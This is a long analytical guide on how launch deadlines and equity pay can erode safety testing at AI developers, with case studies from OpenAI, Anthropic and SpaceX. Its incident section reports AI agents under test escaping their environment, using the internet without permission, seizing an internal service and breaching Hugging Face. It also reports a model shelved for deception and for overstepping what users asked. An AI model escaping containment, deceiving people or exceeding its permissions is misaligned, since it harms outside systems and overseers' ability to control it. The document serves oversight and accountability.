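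One study matched company accounts with injury records that the US workplace safety agency had collected from shops, factories and other sites between 2002 and 2011. The sample contained 35,350 yearly site records from 868 firms, excluding financial and regulated companies (Metroforensics, 2017). According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at firms that missed or comfortably beat them, a difference of one injury for every 216 workers. After allowing for other differences between firms, the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher at those that met or just beat their forecasts.

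*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel's summary of their research, offers two explanations. At firms that just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each worker produced more, which fits with people working faster or longer. Either could raise injuries without anyone having decided to accept more of them.

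The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In all of these settings, an injury has consequences that managers notice, or somebody has the standing to object, so in the multitask model the reward for safety work is higher.

Companies that only just meet their forecasts are not a random group, so the study cannot prove that the forecast caused the injuries. A simple surge in orders does not explain the pattern well, because a company with a surge should beat its forecast comfortably, and companies that did so had fewer injuries. A more serious limitation for studying individual incentives is that the researchers observed firms and sites, not the pay or targets of particular managers. The results are consistent with a company's financial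 target being passed down into a site manager's budget, but the data do not show whether this happened.

Pressure from the stock market does not always make work more dangerous. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found lower injury rates at firms that more analysts followed, especially where internal governance was weak and few workers belonged to unions. Managers at these firms were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Managers have a reason to cut corners to meet analysts' forecasts, but having to answer analysts' questions gives them a reason to keep work safe. A listed AI developer would face both pressures, and the questions would help only if analysts asked about testing.

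### What carries over to AI developers

These effects probably run in the same direction at AI developers, because they do not depend on anything peculiar to drugs or factories. People under pressure from a target or a date gave less care to something that was harder to see. The sizes of the effects do not carry over. A deadline may have tripled the failure rate of drugs, but that is no reason to expect a launch date to do the same for AI models.

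AI researchers are richer than most of the people in these studies, but there is little evidence that wealth protects them from these pressures. Students lied more when they had a goal, even when no money depended on it, and drug officials hurried before holidays without a bonus for doing so. A researcher who doesn't need the money may still hate to hold up a launch that colleagues have worked on for months. Wealth does make it easier to resign, and so does having many companies eager to hire people with scarce skills.

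AI staff also have bargaining power because they are scarce. Caskey and Ozel attribute the weaker link in unionised industries to unions negotiating for safety measures and enforcing them. A sought-after researcher could in principle do the same by refusing to sign off a hurried test. But researchers usually bargain alone, often over pay or computing power, rather than for a whole workforce as unions do. A reviewer should ask whether anyone has used this power to get more time for testing.

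The best reason to expect smaller effects at AI developers is that many people joined them because they cared about safety. Most of the students stayed honest with much less at stake. But FDA reviewers also work for an organisation meant to keep dangerous products off the market, and there is fairly strong, though disputed, evidence that deadlines affected their decisions. Good motives may prevent falsification better than they prevent slightly rushed judgements, which a conscientious person can make without noticing.

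False claims can be easier to catch in AI testing than in the word puzzles, because automated tests can leave detailed logs. A tester who ran one attempt and claimed ten would risk discovery if anyone checked the log. Logs are less useful for showing that a tester stopped looking too soon for better ways to draw out a model's abilities, because the log of a hurried search can look much like that of a thorough search that found nothing.

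The largest difference is how soon anyone would find out. Injuries happen every week and regulators count them. The drug researchers had hundreds of approvals to compare and years of reports from doctors and patients. Suppose 15% of rushed AI models and 5% of others caused a serious incident, the same rates as in Carpenter's corrected figures. Detecting that difference reliably (with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level) would take about 140 models of each kind. A developer that released ten major models a year, half of them rushed, would need 28 years to release that many. If both rates were a hundred times lower, detecting the difference would take nearly 16,000 models of each kind.

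No AI developer will ever have such a record for catastrophic harm. A reviewer can therefore infer little from a clean history about whether a developer's deadlines are damaging its tests, and has to examine the testing itself, for instance by checking whether the number of attempts per task falls as a launch approaches.

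## Checking who gains from a release and who loses from a delay

The decision table has a column for what each decision-maker gains or loses, and pay is the part a reviewer can document best. Five documents cover most of their pay. The reviewer should request them for each person in the table, since the head of testing may have a very different package from the average employee.

| Document | Questions to answer from it |
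|---|---|
| Grant agreement | Does the person hold shares, options or restricted stock units? What has to happen, besides staying, before they own them? |
| Vesting schedule | How much would they give up by leaving this quarter? Does a large instalment fall close to a planned release? |
| Share-sale terms | When can they next sell, how much and at what price? Could a delay or an accident cancel the sale? |
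| Bonus plan | Which results raise this year's bonus, and who decides whether the person achieved them? |
| Securities filing | What do the top executives own, and what has the board chosen to reward? |

How much an employee loses when the share price falls depends heavily on the type of equity they hold. If a $100 share falls by 10%, its owner loses a tenth of its value, but someone with an option to buy it at $80 loses half their potential gain, which drops from $20 to $10. According to Lessin's *Why Tech Comp is Broken and Ideas To Fix It*, startups usually give options to early employees and restricted stock units to later ones. By now an early employee's exercise price may be so low that the option behaves almost like a share, so recent option grants need a closer look than old ones.

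Lessin wants startups to rely less on equity and more on cash bonuses. That would make staff less sensitive to the share price, but bonuses have to be tied to a target, and tying them to a launch could harm testing more than shares do.

Outsiders can usually see only a company's securities filing, and only if the company has sold shares to the public or is about to. *Executive Compensation*, a drafting guide from the law firm Cooley, says that before a US listing a company must disclose its top executives' pay, their equity grants and outstanding awards, and what they receive if they leave. Larger companies must also explain the reasoning behind the pay. If the board has set a safety condition, it should appear in that explanation.

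### What a delay costs one employee

An employee of an imaginary developer holds $6 million in equity. She already owns $2 million of it, and the other $4 million vests in 16 quarterly installments of $250,000. She thinks a new model needs two more months of testing and expects the delay to cut the share price by 10%.

If she gets the delay, her equity loses $600,000 in value. If she resigns in protest, she forfeits $250,000 for every quarter she would otherwise have stayed, up to the full $4 million. If she keeps quiet, she loses nothing for now.

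The $600,000 is a high estimate because it assumes the price never recovers. If she had planned to sell $1 million of shares while the price was down, and it recovered afterwards, she would lose only $100,000. Her objection also may not be enough to delay the release. If it raises the chance of a delay by 20 percentage points, her expected cost is a fifth of $600,000, or $120,000. The person who sets the release date faces the whole amount, so the reviewer has to know who decides before working out what that person stands to lose.

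Resigning also costs less if a competitor will replace the lost equity. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was offering some AI researchers nine-figure pay packages. A sought-after researcher might come out ahead by leaving, while a specialist in compliance or test operations might lose most of the $4 million. The specialist is therefore less free to object, even if both have identical grant agreements.

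### What Anthropic's founders stand to lose

Anthropic filed for an initial public offering (IPO) on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that each of the seven founders held between 231 million and 244 million shares. Each stake would be worth about $21 billion to $30 billion if the IPO valued the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost each founder between $2.1 billion and $3 billion on paper.

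In February and July 2026 the company also granted Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, its president, about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million restricted stock units each. The units begin to vest once Anthropic goes public, then vest quarterly for several years as long as the Amodeis stay. Gerut values the year's grants at about $505 million for each of them at a $2 trillion valuation. That is less than 2% of what each already owns, so the vesting schedule gives them little extra reason to stay or to keep quiet. For the employee in the example, unvested equity makes up two-thirds of the total.

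Stock that starts to vest at an IPO gives its holders a reason to avoid anything that might postpone the IPO, such as a serious accident or news that a model had failed an important test. This vesting condition can therefore encourage them to test models carefully but discourage them from disclosing the results.

Anthropic states in the filing that "Each co-founder is paid equal compensation." This helps safety because no founder earns more than the others when their own department ships a product. But someone who appeals one founder's decision to another is appealing to a person with almost the same financial stake. The trustees who elect most of the board are supposed to be "financially disinterested", which makes their powers more important.

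The headline figure for an executive's annual pay can mislead. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026) placed Dario Amodei's pay in the middle ranks among technology chief executives. *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026) found that about $2.7 million of the $18 million was the cost of protecting him, which gives him no reason to hurry or delay a release. The total also counts his 2025 stock and option awards at about $13 million, but Gerut estimates that they would be worth about $330 million at a $2 trillion valuation. Reviewers should recalculate the value of such awards using the latest share price.

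### Musk's awards at SpaceX

SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI before going public in June 2026, rewards Musk, its chief executive, for reaching milestones. In January its board granted him 1 billion restricted shares in 15 equal parts, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). He will receive all of them only if SpaceX is worth $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people. A second award depends on market value and on building data centres in space. Bloomberg's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026) bases that total on the top market-value targets of the two awards, while Gerut estimates $650 billion to $700 billion.

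An ordinary share's value rises and falls with the price, but an award with milestones pays in steps. About 67 million shares depend on each step of the larger award. The motive to push the price up is strongest when the company is just short of a milestone, much as students in the word-puzzle experiment were most tempted to lie when they had narrowly missed their goal. But the Mars condition is so far from being met that the larger award probably has little influence on when SpaceX releases an AI model. The second award may matter more, since it rewards Musk for expanding computing power. He also controlled 85.1% of the votes before the IPO, so hardly anyone at the company could overrule him.

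### What OpenAI's staff have been able to sell

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, as 李 reported in *IPO前再套现*. Most public information about its staff's equity comes from journalists. The Information reported that the company's stock-based pay had risen more than fivefold in a year, apparently 2024, to $4.4 billion, or 119% of revenue. OpenAI expected that share to fall to 45% the next year and below 10% by the end of the decade.

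Equity in a private company is hard to sell, so OpenAI periodically arranges sales for its staff. They sold outside investors about $1.5 billion of shares in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025, the second time at a valuation of $500 billion. In August 2026 the company itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

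Who benefits from a share sale depends on its terms. In the 2025 sale, only people who had held their shares for more than two years could take part, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation*. A tester who had joined the year before would have held shares worth a large sum on paper but been unable to sell them. The period between a sale's announcement and its completion also needs attention, because bad news in those weeks could deprive staff of a rare chance to cash out.

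Large investors can add another incentive. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI in 2026 depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. This condition would not appear in an employee's grant agreement, but failing to meet it could still reduce the value of the employee's shares. A reviewer should read the main financing agreements alongside the pay documents.

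Staff can sell their shares more freely once a company is listed, but they might also trade on what they know about unreleased models. Anthropic has considered requiring all its employees to sell on schedules fixed in advance, according to AskFuzz's summary of a report by The Information. Such a rule would stop a tester from selling the day before a failed test became public, but she could still hope that the news came out after her next scheduled sale.

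### Whether any of this pay depends on safety

None of the awards that journalists have described from the Anthropic and SpaceX filings depends on safety. For the Amodeis' stock units, Gerut and Reuters mention conditions about staying at Anthropic and completing the IPO. Musk's conditions concern market value, Mars and data centres.

This is fairly good evidence about the large equity awards, since a safety condition on hundreds of millions of dollars would have been news. It is weaker evidence about annual bonuses, where a reporter could easily overlook a small safety component. A reviewer should check the filing's own explanation of how the company sets executive pay before telling a board that its executives have no safety-linked pay. Even that explanation covers very few people, because Anthropic's pay tables leave out the other five founders.

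### The argument that equity makes staff resist a pause

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. A bidder may offer shareholders a high price for a company, planning to make more money by dropping its commitments. A small shareholder may dislike the plan but knows that one vote will not change the outcome, so accepts the money. Directors who want to keep control drop the commitments first, so that the bidder has nothing to gain. Many directors also believe the law requires them to maximise value for shareholders.

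*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had tried to prevent this by protecting their boards from shareholders. It argues that they guarded against the wrong group. Both had given valuable equity to employees and to suppliers of computing power, whom it calls "superstakeholders". They want a higher share price as much as any investor does, and unlike most investors, they can cripple the company by withdrawing their work or computing power.

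The argument depends on how equity changes an employee's attitude to risk. An employee with only a salary gains little if a risky strategy succeeds and may lose her job if it fails, so she has reason to prefer caution. Equity gives her a share of the gains. Normally she would still fear losing her job, but skilled AI workers can find another one quickly. By this reasoning, a developer that pays in equity gives its employees a financial reason to oppose its safety commitments whenever these are expensive.

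*Amoral Drift* also explains why startups do it anyway. They have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them, so a share of future profits is the main thing they can offer. That explanation is weaker for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed. With that much money, it could pay some of its staff entirely in cash, including the people who evaluate its models.

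*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an online essay, applies similar reasoning to a developer that has promised to stop training if its models become too dangerous. A pause would most affect the staff who train the largest models. They tend to have high status and many connections inside the company, and competitors would be eager to hire them. If they left, they would take their knowledge to a developer that had not paused. Management can foresee this and so has a reason never to pause.

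The essay recommends warning staff early, planning other work for them and offering paid leave. One reader added that companies should pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value during a pause, and another suggested buying back shares. OpenAI bought shares from staff who chose to sell in August 2026, though reportedly to let them cash out before an IPO. The essay's author admits knowing almost nothing about how the companies govern themselves, so the prediction rests on reasoning about motives and on a single precedent.

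### The staff revolt at OpenAI

That precedent is the employee revolt at OpenAI in November 2023. The board, which controlled the company through a nonprofit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Large numbers of employees threatened to resign and move to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. Within days Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

When OpenAI dismissed Altman, its staff were waiting for a chance to sell shares. Outside investors then began to pull out of such deals and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. After Altman returned, the sale went ahead. It closed in February 2024, with the investment firm Thrive Capital buying at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year. *Amoral Drift* describes this as an increase of nearly 300%, but it is about 176%. An employee's shares worth $1 million at the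 earlier valuation could now be worth up to $2.8 million, less any dilution from new shares. If the company had collapsed, they might have been worth nothing.

The money gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back, but they had others. Many were surprised by the decision. They may have liked Altman, distrusted the board or feared for work they believed in, and some may have gone along because their whole team was threatening to leave. *Amoral Drift* concedes that its account of the episode is partly speculation. Comparing signatures would help separate these motives. If staff with large unsold holdings were much more likely to threaten to leave than colleagues who had little equity or had already sold it, money would be the better explanation. The comparison would need to account for length of service, since longer-serving employees probably had both more shares and more loyalty to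 Altman.

The episode is better evidence of staff's power than of their attitudes to safety. Staff acting together reversed a decision by a board with full legal authority. But the board had removed a leader without persuading staff that it had a good reason, and it had not asked them to stop work on a dangerous model. Staff might respond very differently to a board that presented clear test results and asked for three months to fix a fault.

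### What weakens the motive

Equity gives staff some reason to prevent a disaster, because shareholders lose money in one too. Suppose that releasing now risks an accident that would make the shares of the employee with $6 million worthless, and that the extra testing would remove that risk. The delay costs her $600,000, or 10% of her $6 million, so on financial grounds alone she should want it only if the chance of the accident is above 10%. If the accident would only halve the share price, the chance has to be above 20%.

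Avoiding a 1% chance of a catastrophe is worth only $60,000 to her as a shareholder, a tenth of what the delay costs, though most people would consider that chance an excellent reason to wait. Her shares cannot fall below zero, however much harm the accident does to everyone else. Equity therefore discourages risks that are likely to ruin the company fairly soon, but does little to discourage risks of unlikely disasters whose victims are mostly outsiders, which are largely the disasters that safety frameworks exist to address.

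Wealth can also make people independent. An employee who has already sold $20 million of shares will hardly notice a loss of $600,000. Many employees are in this position. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). But OpenAI's employees sold $6.6 billion in 2025, although the company would have allowed more than $10 billion. A sale at Anthropic in 2026 also fell short of the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly offered to buy, perhaps because staff expected a better price after the IPO. Employees who keep shares for that reason have more money at stake in the IPO than they needed to. A reviewer should find out how much a decision-maker has sold as well as how much they own.

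There is direct evidence that many employees support slower development in some circumstances. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and a later count was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

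Signing required little sacrifice from them, and the statement did not ask any company to slow down at once. A slowdown by every developer would also hurt each one's share price less than a pause by one alone, since no competitor would gain customers from it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a sign that the company will not slow down unless others do. Yet about five weeks after filing, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, even though billions of dollars of each founder's wealth depended on the share price. The pause shows that equity does not make such a decision impossible, but the company's leaders made the decision, so it is not evidence of how the staff felt.

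The founders' charity pledges are a less convincing reply. Each has promised to give away 80% of their stock. If a founder with $30 billion keeps a fifth of it, a 10% fall in the share price costs them $600 million personally instead of $3 billion. The other $2.4 billion comes out of what their chosen causes would have received, and a committed donor may mind that just as much. A founder could also feel more justified in pressing ahead because the money was for charity. Anthropic describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, so a reviewer should count the full stake until a founder has transferred the shares.

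## Checking whether test results can move a release date

A reviewer who knows what each decision-maker gains from a release still has to find out whether a bad test result can delay it. If the company releases every model on the planned day whatever the testers find, it is not letting test results influence its release decisions.

The reviewer compares the developer's launch calendar with its testing records. For each model released in the past two years, the reviewer needs to know when managers set the launch date, when engineers froze the model, and when testing began and ended. The reviewer then counts the releases that test results delayed and finds out who could have given the testers more time.

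### What to look for in the dates

Suppose a developer's managers decide on March 2 to schedule a launch for April 20. Training takes longer than planned, so the engineers freeze the model two weeks late, but the managers keep the launch date.

| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers freeze the model and testing begins | March 23 | April 6 |
| Testing ends | April 13 | April 17 |
| Launch | April 20 | April 20 |
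| Days of testing | 21 | 11 |
| Days left to act on the results | 7 | 3 |

The testers lose nearly half their time, although nobody decided that this model needed less testing. Testing comes near the end, so delays in earlier work leave less time for it. If the reviewer asked the managers whether they had cut the testing, they could truthfully say no.

The gap between the end of testing and the launch also matters. If the launch is planned for April 20 and a serious fault takes ten days to fix and retest, reporting the fault on April 10 causes no delay, but reporting it on April 17 delays the launch by a week. Testers know that when testing runs late, reporting a serious fault is more likely to delay the launch.

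A launch date also becomes harder to move once outsiders rely on it, such as when the company has given it to customers or hired a venue. Before then, the date can slip without anyone outside noticing. The reviewer should therefore record when the company first told outsiders the date. The reviewer can also plot the dates of safety approvals. The FDA's drug approvals bunched just before its deadlines, and if a developer's approvals bunch just before its launches, the launch schedule probably determines how long the reviews take.

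### How much a record of delays proves

A developer that has never delayed a release may have a useless check, or its models may have been good. Suppose that a working check would delay one release in ten. The chance of seeing no delays in ten releases would then be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so such a record is weak evidence that the check is useless. The chance falls below 5% only after 29 releases without a delay.

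A company may describe a delay as a safety measure when the product was unfinished or it lacked the computing power to run it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was discussing a slowdown for safety reasons while a shortage of computing power had forced it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Both motives can be real, but a company that cannot serve its existing customers loses less by postponing a new model. Before counting a delay as evidence that test results can move a release date, the reviewer should ask for a test result recorded before managers decided to postpone.

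Short delays count as well. If a launch slipped by four days because a tester wanted to repeat an experiment, that is good evidence that the tester's opinion mattered. Such delays will never make the news, but an internal auditor can find them by comparing old versions of the launch calendar.

### Who could have given the testers more time

On paper, OpenAI's leadership decides whether to delay a release, and a board committee oversees its decisions under the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for a delay but cannot impose one.

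Other people may handle such requests day to day. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) relays a New York Times story in which OpenAI employees said that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. A reviewer filling in the decision table for OpenAI should start with Brockman and Stuckey and ask each when he last agreed to a request for more time.

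The reviewer should also ask the testers what they wanted but did not request, and why, because the people who set the release date cannot report requests that never reached them. A tester who has watched two colleagues fail to get an extra week may not ask for one.

### The decisions behind the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents, and the public record of the staff's decisions is unusually detailed.

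Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models would come out on time. The employees said OpenAI then added no security measures. The New York Times saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, and Business Standard ran the Times story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

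The table below lists the later decisions. Most of the dates come from *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which compiles a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures. The events of July 17 come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
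|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team saw an agent using the internet without permission | Did not shut down the run |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which researchers traced to an evaluation | Decided that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| July 5–7 | A second alert revealed that agents had taken control of an internal service | Made partial repairs, then resumed the cybersecurity evaluations |
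| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–21 | A third alert led to evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible | Began stopping the evaluation, then told Hugging Face and the public |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI knew its models had caused the breach | Shut down the research models, stopped training and inference, and found one last copy still running |

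The breach happened between July 10 and July 13, a few days after the evaluations resumed. Sixty-four days passed between the first observation and the discovery of the last running copy.

The people who made these decisions did not all know the same things. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the significance of what another team had seen in May. This plausibly explains the decision to resume. Rasmussen described the same problem in the ferry disaster.

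It explains less about June 27. By then researchers had connected the alert to the agents' behaviour, but Constantin reports that the on-call staff still decided to let the evaluation continue. They may have thought misbehaviour inside a research environment could not hurt anyone. OpenAI says nobody yet understood the wider implications. June 27 was a Saturday and July 5 was the Sunday of a holiday weekend, so a reviewer should find out who was working and whether any of them had the authority to stop a run.

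Nguyen and colleagues describe the May observation as a warning that OpenAI ignored and the June alert as one that it overrode. "Ignored" is stronger than the evidence for May supports, because a team can see something odd, think it minor and not know whom to tell. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, so staff probably lacked clear rules on these points before.

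OpenAI judged its staff differently in two documents published on the same day. The full technical report concluded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary used "should have". The online commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* found the difference alarming. The summary's wording admits that somebody fell short, not just that an earlier response was possible. A reviewer would want to know which written rule, if any, the staff had failed to follow.

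### Whether the release schedule was to blame

When asked for better monitoring, the executives replied about the launch, which is the most direct evidence in the case that a release schedule weakened a safeguard. OpenAI's later analysis also suggests that the request was a good one. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these evaluations. The company calculates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

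That calculation somewhat overstates what the monitors would have caught, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the breach. The version available in the spring might have missed more. But even a weaker system might have raised an alarm that prompted someone to look again at what the May team had seen.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some protections. The evaluation was meant to find out what the models could do, and the full set of customer restrictions might have made them appear less capable than they were. This does not explain the lack of monitoring, since monitoring a test need not change its difficulty. A likelier reason is the time and computing power that monitoring requires.

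A stronger objection to blaming the schedule is that the model behind most of the activity had no release date. OpenAI built it for internal research and never planned to sell it. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, put its share of the agents at 95%. A deadline could still have mattered indirectly if staff had rushed to set up evaluations for models with release dates and then reused the same arrangements for this one. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the intrusion. But nobody has published evidence that the on-call staff in June or the security leaders in July were thinking about a launch.

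The account of the emails is also incomplete. The employees spoke anonymously, and the brief reply they describe may have come with reasons the newspaper did not report. 杨 reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes every security report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and needs to improve faster. This general assurance does not address whether executives gave the schedule as their reason. A director could find out in an afternoon by reading the emails.

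Outside investigators have not filled these gaps. OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the incident. Jackson and Ford report that the researchers had six days and could look only at the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the May decision and almost everything OpenAI did after the breach. They were asked to study the agents' behaviour and did not assess the company's safeguards or its own investigation.

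Nguyen and colleagues argue that official inquiries should begin with management's decisions, not with why the models misbehaved. This is clearly right for a reviewer of incentives, but they go too far in treating the models' behaviour as a distraction. Staff can judge a risk correctly only if they know what the models are likely to do. In June and July, OpenAI's staff seem to have underestimated what the models were likely to do, whether or not they faced a deadline.

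### When safety did move the schedule

After the breach, OpenAI began to change its schedule. In August the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and moved staff to security and safety work. OpenAI said the cost and the delays to its research were great.

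OpenAI also delayed Astra's release. On August 7, it decided that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the delay on August 26. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and the model was on sale by September 11.

The gap of ten days or less between Astra's final rating and its launch is weak evidence that the launch date came first, because OpenAI had treated Astra as possibly Critical since early August and could have prepared the safeguards while it finished the tests. The reviewer would need to know when managers set the new launch date and when the safeguards passed their own tests.

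In a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, apparently in the same week the pause began. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, described the company's pace of releases that month as "breakneck". The launches did not break the pause, since Sol and Luna had presumably finished training. But a pause in training mainly delays models that are months from release, so an assessor should record it separately from a delayed launch.

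On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

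This is the clearest known case of test results stopping a launch at OpenAI. The company had a model, a planned release month and a competitive reason to go ahead, but it gave up the launch because of what its testers found. In the spring, executives had told employees who had a similar worry that tests must not delay the schedule.

### A working check or a response to scandal

Between those two decisions, OpenAI came under worldwide criticism. Siddiqui links its new caution in September to resignations, public warnings by former researchers and its own disclosures about misbehaving agents. The company announced the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra on the day The Wall Street Journal reported it, and the day before a White House meeting on AI that Brockman was due to attend. Releasing a deceptive model that autumn would have badly damaged OpenAI's reputation if something had gone wrong.

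In the multitask model, a scandal raises b₂, the reward for safety work. Executives who expect regulators and journalists to examine the next launch have a selfish reason to listen to testers. A check that works for this reason still counts, but it may stop working when the attention fades.

We cannot tell from the shelving whether OpenAI has a lasting check or one that depends on public attention, because either would probably have led it to shelve the model. Suppose a lasting check would stop a model with these faults 90% of the time in any year, while one that depends on public attention would stop it 80% of the time in September 2026 but only 10% of the time in a quiet year. OpenAI's decision to stop the model in September then multiplies the odds in favour of a lasting check by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. The same decision in a quiet year would multiply them by 9. The percentages are invented,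 but any reasonable ones would make a decision to stop the model far more informative in a quiet year.

The earlier delay to Astra is in one respect better evidence, because OpenAI had defined the Critical level and its consequences in its framework well before it tested the model. When the tests suggested that Astra had reached that level, OpenAI delayed the release, as a safety framework should require. But OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face breach at the time and gives both the breach and the test results as reasons for slowing down, so it is impossible to say how long the test results alone would have delayed the release.

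It is less clear which standard GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. If OpenAI had set a written limit on deception in advance, the result left managers little choice. If managers decided after seeing the results, they used good judgement this time, but the same freedom would let them approve a similar model under more commercial pressure. A reviewer should ask for the written limit and its date.

The order of events inside the company would also help separate the effect of the tests from that of the publicity. Researchers may have recorded the failed tests and recommended against release before anyone knew a newspaper was about to publish. But if managers changed their minds only after journalists called, the publicity probably mattered more than the tests.

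Later evidence is mixed. In November, OpenAI described new powers to review and halt its work, and said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three researchers dismissed at the start of October accused OpenAI of punishing them for being outspoken about safety or working with outsiders. The company denies this. In late November, researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic still accused management of putting the race ahead of safety, according to Axios reporting recounted in NV's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

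Competition will make any new habit harder to keep. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic replied that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had made the pause necessary. Altman wanted rivals to slow down too. Anthropic's November pause on releases meant OpenAI risked less by waiting. OpenAI's check would face a harder test if a failed result came just after a competitor had launched something better.

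### Signs that the launch date is in charge

No single sign proves that a developer's tests cannot delay a launch, and most signs have an innocent explanation. The table lists each sign with the record most likely to show whether tests can delay a launch.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Record to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The company announces the launch date before testing ends | It has moved announced dates before | Earlier versions of the launch calendar |
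| Testing shrinks when engineers freeze the model late | The new version needed fewer tests | Planned and completed attempts at each task |
| Approvals arrive in the last day or two before launch | Reviewers had been reading draft results for weeks | Dated comments on the drafts |
| Staff restart a run soon after a security incident | They found and fixed the cause | The name of whoever approved the restart, and what that person knew |
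| Managers set the pass mark after seeing the results | The test was new and nobody knew what to expect | Dated versions of the threshold |
| Every safety delay follows bad publicity | The publicity and the delay had the same cause | Delays in quiet months, including short ones |
| Nobody ever refuses an exception | Staff ask only for reasonable ones | Requests that staff changed or withdrew |

An assessor with little time should start with requests to skip a test, shorten it or launch before the results are complete. A developer may have only a few major releases a year but dozens of these requests, so a pattern appears sooner. If a careful manager would refuse one request in four, the chance of that manager approving 20 in a row is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

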